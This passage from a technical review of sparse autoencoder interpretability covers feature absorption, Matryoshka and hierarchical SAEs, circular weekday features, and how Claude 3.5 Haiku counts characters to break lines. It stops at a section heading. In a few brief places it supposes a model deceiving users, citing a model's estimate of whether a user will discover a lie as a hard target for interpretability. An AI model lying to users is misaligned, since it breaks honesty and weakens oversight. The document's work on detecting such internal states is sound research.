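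These cases are much harder to tell apart when the right answers aren't known. Suppose a latent labeled "deception" is inactive on false invoices. The model might not treat false invoices as deception, or a latent for invoices might have absorbed the deception direction. Researchers could train a probe on labeled examples of deception and check whether its direction is present, as Chanin and colleagues did for letters. But that requires choosing the concept in advance, which SAEs are meant to avoid. Without such a check, an inactive deception latent is only weak evidence that a text contains no deception.

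### Matryoshka SAEs

The most prominent attempt to prevent absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In the main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, the first 2,048 latents have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all five sizes:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (The full loss has another term that discourages dead latents.)

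This means that exceptions increase the error. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is in a later one. On "short", which is (1, 1), the smallest group can reconstruct (1, 0) if the "starts with S" latent is active, which gives a squared error of 1. If that latent is off, the group reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The "short" latent can't reduce this error, because the smallest group's reconstruction doesn't include it.

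Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with BatchTopK, a common type of SAE that fixes the average number of active latents. They trained both SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested SAE also did better on tests of removing one concept without disturbing others, though it took about 50% longer to train. In a separate experiment on a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and another for female names that still responded to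 "Lily".

These are large gains for a simple change, and they support Bussmann and colleagues' view that absorption comes from the training objective and isn't a fundamental limit of SAEs. It is less certain how much the change worsens the model's predictions. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs preserved them about as well as other SAEs at higher values of L0. Jin and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, found that Matryoshka SAEs were the only type they compared that made the predictions worse.

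### Feature hedging

Matryoshka SAEs are also more prone to a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes related features, because a blend gives a lower reconstruction error than one feature alone.

Suppose an SAE has room for only one latent, and one S-word in five is "short". If the latent adds (1, 0) for every S-word, it rebuilds ordinary S-words perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on "short", for an average of 0.2. If it adds (1, 0.2) instead, the error is 0.04 on ordinary S-words and 0.64 on "short", for an average of 0.16. The blend has a lower average error, even though it rebuilds no S-word exactly. In a trained example with the same proportions, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one.

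Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, while absorption gets worse as it gets wider, so changing the width can't eliminate both. Hedging also doesn't require a hierarchy of features, only features that are positively or negatively correlated. To test for hedging in real SAEs, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained SAE, continues the training and measures how far the old latents shift along the new latents' directions. A large shift suggests that the old latents had been representing features that had no latents of their own. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

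The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the right weights can make the two roughly cancel. When each group had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, the SAE beat both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on several tests and still had little absorption. But a single set of weights can't balance every pair of features, and some absorption and hedging remained.

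### Other designs, and a test of their hierarchies

Jin and colleagues keep the SAE's structure and add a penalty computed across a batch of tokens. For each latent, they square its strengths on those tokens, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose a batch has 100 S-words, one of which is "short". Without absorption, the general latent scores √100 and the "short" latent √1, for a total of 11. With absorption, they score √99 and √2, for a total of about 11.36, so absorption now increases the penalty. The penalty applies only to latents with similar directions, because it could otherwise merge unrelated features. This method reduced absorption more than any other they tested that preserved reconstruction quality, though Matryoshka SAEs still had less.

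Other researchers build the hierarchy into the SAE itself. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each general latent its own small SAE for finer distinctions. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues assign each specific latent a more general parent and allow it to be active only when its parent is. On GPT-2, their SAE had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka SAE, but many of its latents were dead.

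Cao and colleagues also found that latents can look like parent and child without being related in meaning. One latent responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it is also weakly active whenever another latent responds to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". A method based only on which latents are active together would classify the party latent as a child of the time latent.

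Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues tested six types of SAE in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026). They used activations from models processing images, so the results may not carry over to text. For most of the SAEs, they built a hierarchy by linking latents that were usually active together. They then used another 500,000 images to check whether child latents were more specific than their parents and whether each pair responded consistently.

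Even a standard SAE's latents formed sensible groups, but most hierarchies had only two levels. Matryoshka designs reduced the usual kind of absorption, in which the general latent switches off. A softer kind persisted, in which both latents are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. In the design with a small SAE inside each general latent, the same latents were consistently active together. But the children were generally no more specific than their parents, so forcing latents into a hierarchy doesn't ensure that the hierarchy is meaningful.

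A variant of the Matryoshka design produced one of the better hierarchies when applied to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The hierarchy had a general latent for "pool" that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this group to CLIP's training on language, in which the same word refers to very different things. If they are right, the category comes from the model, not the SAE. But they built the hierarchy from latents that were active together, and they acknowledge that this method sometimes groups latents that merely happen to coincide.

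## Days of the week on a circle: features with more than one dimension

An ordinary SAE gives each latent a single direction, which suits a quantity that fits on a line. Days of the week don't fit on a line, because Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends even though they are one day apart. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found several features that need at least two dimensions, including one in which the days lie in order around a circle.

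### Irreducible features

Anyone can pair two unrelated numbers and call them a two-dimensional feature, so the term needs a stricter definition. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, it splits into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place are roughly independent, so they count as two features. A feature representing dog breeds is also reducible if each breed has its own direction and no text mentions more than one. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

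Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices that measure how close a feature comes to splitting:

S = the minimum, over all rotations, of I(a; b)

M = the maximum, over all v and c, of the share of inputs for which |v · f + c| < ε √(average of (v · f + c)²)

In the separability index S, a and b are the two parts of the feature after a rotation, and I is how much you can infer about one from the other. If some rotation makes the parts independent, S is zero. The mixture index M is the largest share of the feature's values f that fit in a thin band. The vector v sets the band's angle, c sets its position, and ε, which is 0.1 in the main tests, sets its width. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

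Suppose the seven days are equally common and sit at the corners of a regular heptagon. A thin band can cover at most two corners, so M is 2/7, or 29%. If each day instead had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the band where Monday's coordinate is zero would contain the other six days, and M would be 86%. On the heptagon, any one coordinate narrows the day down to one or two possibilities, so S is about 1.95 bits.

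### Finding the circles

An SAE needs several latents to rebuild a two-dimensional feature, and their directions should lie close to the same plane. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt activations using one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions of greatest variation.

They divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups. After looking through about half of the groups, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 groups using the two indices, the days of the week came 9th and the other two came 15th and 28th. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model. These circles also included "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

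The search found only a few such features among thousands of groups. Engels and colleagues don't know whether these features are rare, mostly have more than two dimensions, or were present but hard to interpret. People recognise a circle of months because they know the calendar, but a circle representing an unfamiliar quantity could easily look like noise.

### Adding days by turning the circle

A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7 and place day d at (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7), so that each day is a seventh of a turn from the next. Adding k days then rotates the point by k sevenths of a turn:

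cos 2π(d + k)/7 = cos(2πd/7) cos(2πk/7) − sin(2πd/7) sin(2πk/7)

sin 2π(d + k)/7 = sin(2πd/7) cos(2πk/7) + cos(2πd/7) sin(2πk/7)

For example, Saturday is day 6, at (0.62, −0.78), and a turn of three days has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43. The formulas give 0.62 × (−0.90) + 0.78 × 0.43 = −0.22 and 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.62 × 0.43 = 0.97, which are the coordinates of Tuesday, day 2. Although 6 + 3 is 9, there is no need to subtract 7, because nine sevenths of a turn ends in the same place as two sevenths.

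Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every day of the week and every duration from one to seven days. They did the same for months, with durations of up to twelve months.

| | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

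GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

For the other two models, the researchers trained a probe to find the circle in the activation at the day's token. They moved the point for, say, Monday to the position for Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. If later layers read the day from the circle, the answer to "two days from Monday" should change from Wednesday to Saturday. They made all six replacements in each of the 49 questions. In early layers, these replacements had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day.

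The circle found through the SAE also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it gave the answer for the new day an average lead of 2.01 logits over the original answer, compared with 2.58 for the probe's circle. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a lead of 2 makes one answer about seven times as likely as the other. When the researchers reused both circles in layer 6, the SAE's still gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect. The SAE seems to have found a more robust version of the feature.

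These experiments show that a day's position on the circle is enough to determine which day the models calculate from, but not that the models calculate by rotating that position. A full turn should be the easiest rotation, since it leaves every point where it was, but Mistral got all seven questions about "seven days from" wrong and answered "Sunday" to four of them. This is only a hint that Mistral doesn't use rotation, because it got 11 of the 12 equivalent questions about months right.

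### What seven separate latents leave out

Now suppose an SAE has one latent for each day, and a researcher sees only the seven labels and when each latent is active. Several things are missing from that list:

- **Distance.** On a circle of radius 1, days that are one, two and three days apart are separated by 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. In the list, Monday is as different from Tuesday as it is from Thursday.
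- **Order.** Seven items can form a ring in 360 different ways, and nothing in the list favours the calendar's.
- **The operation.** A rotation gives the answer for any day and any duration. With separate latents, "three days later" is a set of seven replacements to look up, and the whole task needs a table of 49 answers.

This loss is easy to overlook because readers already know that Monday comes before Tuesday, so they supply the order themselves without learning whether the model represents it. They couldn't supply the order for a quantity they didn't already know.

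SAE training favours such a list for the same reason that it favours exceptions to "starts with S". Monday's point is (0.62, 0.78). Rebuilding it from two perpendicular latents incurs a sparsity penalty of 1.41λ, while using a single latent that points at Monday incurs a penalty of λ. This latent's direction has a dot product of 1 with Monday and at most 0.62 with any other day, so the encoder can keep it inactive on the other days by subtracting 0.62, then scale up what is left for Monday. Seven such latents rebuild all seven days perfectly, with one active at a time.

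A quantity that can take any value around the circle needs more latents. If only one of N evenly spaced latents is active at a time, the largest error is sin(180°/N) times the radius. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and within 1% takes 315. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature with n dimensions, an allowed error of ε and at most k active latents, where k is less than n, the number of latents needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power (n − k)/k. They also show that a penalty on total activity, like the one above, favours extra directions even when a few latents could rebuild the feature exactly.

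In a small experiment, Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten latents on points from a circle. The latents' directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents were active on each point. No position on a uniform circle is a more natural place for a latent than any other, so the boundaries between latents don't reflect any division in the data.

Each piece can still look like a human concept. A "Tuesday" latent could have perfect precision and recall, and switching it off could have the effect its label suggests. Most checks in earlier sections test one latent at a time, so a latent can pass them without anyone noticing that it is one of seven pieces of a larger feature.

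### How real SAEs divide up curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how SAEs handle a range of such features. A manifold, in this context, is a curved line or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies. They point out that an SAE that rebuilds activations well must preserve a manifold's shape somehow, so what matters is whether its latents are organised in a way that lets people see it. They distinguish three outcomes:

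| | Latents used for the manifold | Pairs of these latents |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few, and the same ones for every point | Active together |
| Shattering | Many, each for its own part | Rarely active together |
| Dilution | Many, in overlapping sets | Some active together, others not |

To capture a manifold, an SAE can use no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised SAE will capture a manifold if its reconstruction error is low, some set of latents spans exactly the same space as the manifold, and no two latents in the whole SAE point in very similar directions. For a circle, this last condition means that the cosine similarity between any two latents must be below 1/3. Neighbouring latents in the seven-day example have a similarity of 0.62, so an SAE that contains them doesn't meet the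 condition.

They first trained SAEs on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, with four shapes in each data point. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. When more were active, the SAEs spread each shape over many redundant latents.

They then trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They examined manifolds for temperature, age, colour, years and days of the week, among others. For each manifold, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more latents than dimensions, so the SAEs had not captured the manifolds compactly. Bhalla and colleagues classify the typical result as dilution.

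Individual latents were often still selective. On the weekday manifold, different latents responded most strongly to different days. On the year manifold, some latents responded to years in one decade, and others to years with the same last digit. A person could easily label all of these latents without learning that each set belongs to a single curve.

Reconstructing a manifold requires knowing which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by direction, but latents that capture the same circle can be perpendicular, or point in opposite directions if they are on opposite sides of it. Bhalla and colleagues compared this approach with measures of which latents are active together. One was the Ising model, which estimates whether one latent makes another more or less likely to be active, after accounting for all the others. The Ising model and a simpler measure of joint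 activity clearly separated latents for colours, days and temperature, while similarity of direction did not. However, this comparison used only three latents per manifold, and grouping by direction had found the weekday circle in two other models.

The Ising method also worked without a list of quantities to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still describe this kind of regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the signal.

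They suggest that manifolds explain several known problems with SAEs, including unreliable steering and misleading labels. For example, steering along one local latent can move an activation off the curve. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the missing first letters in the previous section involved a feature that a single direction detects well.

### Latents with several dimensions

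Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) replaces single latents with groups that each have several directions. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six directions each and, on each token, activates the 20 groups with the strongest overall response. An active group can use all its directions without increasing the penalty, so dividing a circle between groups no longer reduces the penalty. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

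In Mistral 7B, an ordinary SAE represents the months mainly with twelve latents, while SASA represents them mainly with two groups. In the stronger group, the average positions of the months form a complete ring in calendar order.

For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three other types of SAE, with the same total number of directions and the same training data:

| | SASA | Best of the others |
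|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Absorption within families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Language model's predictions preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Score for verbal labels | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The score for identifying members may overstate SASA's advantage. The test compared one group of six directions with up to six ordinary latents, both chosen by how well they detected the whole family. Six latents that each respond to a single country can't distinguish dozens of countries, even if the full SAE has a latent for every one.

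The lower label score is consistent with the fact that "days of the week" describes when a group is active, but not what a position within the group means. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding meaningful coordinates inside a group often takes manual inspection. A group can also hold more than one family of concepts. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. This group could be one general feature for calendar time, or several features that happen to fit into its six dimensions.

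Steering showed that the groups affect Mistral's output. Adding a vector from the weekday group raised the probability that the next word was a weekday from 5.0% to 80.1%. On prompts where a weekday was likely, removing the part of the activation that lay in the group's space lowered that probability from 90.0% to 45.2%. But these changes only made weekdays in general more or less likely, which a single direction might also do. Moving the activation within the group's space and checking whether the predicted day changes from Monday to Thursday would be a better test of the extra dimensions.

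### Whether seven directions would do

Treating the days of the week as a multi-dimensional feature might be unnecessary. Engels and colleagues accept that any multi-dimensional feature can be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones, so the argument is about which description is more useful. Detecting whether a text mentions Tuesday takes only one good latent. Seven directions are also enough to replace one day with another. In their main interventions, Engels and colleagues only moved a point to one of the seven days' positions, so a table of seven vectors would have worked just as well.

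The circle would have an advantage if positions between the days meant something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly closer to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined these shifts, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Times of day moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

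They also steered the model along the circle while it completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving equally far in a direction outside the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

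Sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues steered the activation around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the days of the week behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

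That is good evidence that seven directions capture most of what matters about the days of the week in this model. The same may not be true of continuous quantities such as temperature or colour, which Gupta and colleagues did not test. Even for days of the week, the gaps between days may not be empty, since Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral.

Llama 3.1 8B does not use the circle to add days, although arithmetic is the remaining argument for the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model converts the day to a number, adds in base 10 and converts the result back to a day. For example, to find the day three days after Saturday, it computes 6 + 3 = 9 and then converts 9 to Tuesday.

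The model's mistakes fit this account. It answered 91.8% of weekday questions correctly for durations of up to seven days. With durations of up to fourteen days, it got 95.2% right when the sum was no more than 7, but only 64.9% when the sum was larger and had to wrap around. Rotation would work equally well in both cases. Longer durations probably account for some of the drop, though.

Feucht and colleagues also moved parts of the model's activations from one question to another. When they inserted the part that held the result of an ordinary sum, such as 6 + 8, into a question about months, the model often answered February, the fourteenth month counting from January. When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model output 14. The circle for the answer became reliably detectable only several layers after the model had combined the two inputs. They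 studied only one model, so Mistral may work differently.

The case for seven separate directions is strong for weekdays in Llama. But the arithmetic relies on other circles, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The model represents the sum by its position on these circles, so 9 is stored partly as "odd" and partly as "ends in 9". Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers by adjusting both coordinates of the relevant circles, using probes trained only on ordinary addition. The same method worked for weekdays, months and hours. An SAE could also split these circles into separate latents, and the year latents that are active every ten years look like the result of such a split.

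## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

People have names for days and numbers, but they rarely think about how many characters a line of text has used so far. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, uses this count to decide where to start a new line.

### The task

Many of the texts that models learn from, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, which aren't marked with their lengths. To predict a newline (the token that ends a line), the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one and check whether the next word fits in the space left.

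One test prompt has a line limit of 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku predicts it.

For larger tests, the researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the new breaks with high probability. To find the variables involved, the researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once. They then traced which latents influenced which others on the aluminum prompt.

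### A count that lies on a curve

Ten latents track the character count. Two of them were active on the word "called", one that covers counts of about 35 to 55 and another that covers about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider further along the line, and for most counts, two latents are active.

A linear probe can predict the count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Even so, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through several dimensions, rather than lying along one direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among the averages. The ten latents sit at intervals along the curve, and combining two or three neighbouring ones reconstructs the points in between quite accurately.

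A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish and all the counts at a similar distance from the origin. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a straight line, the last would be 150 times as far from the origin as the first, and transformers rescale activations in a way that would undo much of that difference. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions for a single number.

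A simplified example shows what the extra dimensions do. Put the counts around a circle and give the count at angle θ this vector:

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

The cosine similarity of two counts separated by an angle Δ is then (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5. Dropping the last two coordinates and replacing √5 with √3 changes it to (1 + 2 cos Δ)/3.

| Separation | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
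|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions | 1 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.13 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

With five dimensions, nearby counts are easier to tell apart, but similarity no longer falls steadily as the gap between two counts grows. It drops below zero and then rises again. Haiku's activations have the same ripple. Gurnee and colleagues show that it appears when you take an arrangement in which each count resembles only its neighbours and fit it as closely as possible into a few dimensions.

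Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same places. A line of text has a beginning, unlike a uniform circle, and the researchers suspect that this fixes the latents' positions. They also found some splitting, where several latents covered the same counts but responded differently to long and short lines.

Attention heads, the parts of a layer that let the activation at one token draw on earlier tokens, do most of the counting. In the first few tokens of a line, one of these heads draws mainly on the last newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. After about eight tokens, it no longer draws on the newline, so its output favours a count of about 40, adjusted for the length of the recent tokens. Other heads do the same over different stretches of the line. The output of each head in the first layer varies along roughly one direction, and only the sum of these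 outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The count is still approximate, and probes for it are typically off by about five characters.

### Rotating one curve against another

At each newline, a separate set of latents tracks the width of the line that just ended. To detect that the current line is nearly full, the model has to compare the number of characters in it so far with that width. An attention head can make this comparison because it computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head draws on that key's token.

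In the model's ordinary activations, the directions for a count and for the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate the two curves into alignment, raising the similarity to almost 1. Each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so the heads attend strongly to the last newline when the line is almost full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

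Suppose that both curves are circles on which each character takes up 2 degrees, and that the head turns the count forward by six characters. For a count i and a width k, the dot product is:

score = cos(2° × (k − i − 6))

The score depends only on k − i, the number of characters left. It is 0.998 for a count of 42 in a line of 50, and also for 92 in a line of 100, but −0.24 for 42 in a line of 100. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the score could only be a multiple of i × k. That would give 2,100 for 42 in a line of 50 and 4,200 for 42 in a line of 100, so the score would be higher with more room left. This is a better argument for extra dimensions than the weekday circle, because the rotation is useful to the model.

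A single boundary head gives the same score on either side of its peak, so it can't determine how many characters are left. In the example, four and eight characters left give the same score. One of Haiku's heads has a similar output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, and the outputs of three of them add up to a curve on which the numbers of characters left are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance.

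### Whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through its layers, Haiku represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. Adding the two representations gives a rough grid, with one quantity along each side, and a flat boundary separates the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should end and one where it shouldn't, the boundary would rank them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the word that comes next.

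On the aluminum prompt, the latent that most influences the answer is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs are a latent that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line. Other latents make a newline less likely when the word only just fits.

Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate, or how it handles a next word made up of several tokens.

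### Changing the count

The researchers tested the account by removing the dimensions that hold the character count from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Making this swap within the six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Similar interventions on the two dimensions for the number of characters left had the same effect.

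The researchers then used the mechanism to predict a mistake Haiku would make. Some of the counting heads normally draw on the previous newline, but in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, they draw on the marker "@@". When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads drew partly on the marker, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline reliably.

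To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, they tried 180 pairs of characters. The newline had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt, and it usually remained the top prediction after the insertion. A few pairs disrupted the prediction badly, most of them related to code, including ">>", "}}", "||" and "@@". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because someone who knew only that Haiku can wrap text would have no reason to expect "@@" to interfere.

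### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. Three dimensions captured 94% to 98% of the variance in these models, although the test used only one line width, 150 characters. How well a model predicts newlines doesn't depend on size alone. GPT-2 XL predicted about 20% of them correctly, while Pythia 410M, which is about a quarter as large, predicted 64%. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from how much wrapped text the models saw in training.

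Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that Llama 3.1 8B uses its curve, which is shaped like a helix. Removing the three dimensions that contain the helix made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then fine-tuned the model to bring the helix closer to an ideal one, without training it on correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Most of the gain must therefore have come from other changes caused by the training, so even a perfect understanding of the helix would not fully explain where Llama breaks a line.

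### What makes the count hard to find

People have no everyday concept for "about 40 characters into this line", so nobody would think to look for it without the task in mind. Reading the passages that activate one of these latents doesn't help much either, because they can be on any subject and share only a position that a reader would have to count to notice. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of latents that seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and could not tell them apart by reading examples. One group tracked how much space was left when the previous line ended. This helps predict the first word of the next line, which must have been too long for that space. T-Tech found that automatic labels for position latents in open models often sounded plausible but missed what the latents track.

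Even correct labels would make the description of the method needlessly complicated. If ten latents represent the count and another ten represent the width, someone would have to list the interactions of 100 pairs. Describing the same comparison as a rotation with a fixed offset takes one sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort a "complexity tax". They think a description in terms of latents leaves out a simpler structure, not that the latents are wrong.

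### How far this resembles a loop counter

The character count supports Smith's argument that a variable such as a loop counter can be hard to label because it makes sense only within the procedure that uses it. A latent for "35 to 55 characters" looks pointless until you know that another part of the model compares the count with the line's width.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a case even closer to Smith's. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words, and found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the end approaches. The heads compare position with target length using aligned curves, as Haiku's do. They then built probes from the heads' output one or two words before the end of a sentence, and ran them on ordinary text and chat conversations. The probes were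 highly active near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and the cells of text tables. Someone who saw only these examples might not see what they have in common, which fits Smith's view that a loop counter would be very hard to interpret in isolation. The researchers chose the examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how much of the heads' activity is counting down.

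Smith's counter differs from the character count because it tracks how often the network has repeated an internal step, which can't be read off the text. A short program can count the characters in a line for millions of tokens. Smith made an exception for features that can be counted this way, giving an item's position in a list as an example. The character count therefore shows that models have variables whose purpose is clear only from the procedure, but not that they have variables with no counterpart in the text. The length of the next word comes closer to being such a variable, because it depends on a word that the model expects and has not yet written. The researchers had no exact value for this length to compare with, so they used the length of the word that actually came next.

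### How much the researchers had to know

Gurnee and colleagues knew the task, but made little progress when they first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone. They had not separated the current count from the line's width, did not expect the width to appear only at newlines, and began with probes that assumed a straight line. The crosscoder's latents led them to the right variables, but these latents were also confusing until the researchers ran them on synthetic text with a known count and width at every token.

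They also chose a favourable task. Wrapped text is common in training data, Haiku handles it well, and a program can compute the right answers. Even so, they say the geometric analysis took a lot of researcher time, and they call their success "an existence proof more than a general recipe".

Models may represent other quantities less cleanly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three open models. They found clean curves when a model could work out the quantity locally from the tokens. When it had to combine information from different positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The character count doesn't fit this division neatly, because a model has to add it up over many tokens and its representation is still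 a clean curve.

Dunefsky and colleagues' method requires less prior knowledge. They needed known answers for only one task, and then searched unlabelled text for other uses of the same heads. They found the DNA sequences this way and then studied them in controlled experiments. Bhalla and colleagues' method, which groups latents that are active together, doesn't even need a starting task, but a person still has to recognise what varies along each curve it finds.

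Both approaches become harder when nobody can calculate the right answer. A program can label every token with its distance from the last newline, but not with a model's estimate of how likely a user is to discover a lie. If the model represents that estimate on a curve, researchers would have no synthetic text with known values to test it on.

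## Two sparse autoencoders, two lists of features

Most of the studies so far relied on the latents of a single trained dictionary. An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, a different seed should lead to the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed. With 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. That result dates from January 2025, and work from 2026 helps explain it.

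### Finding the pairs

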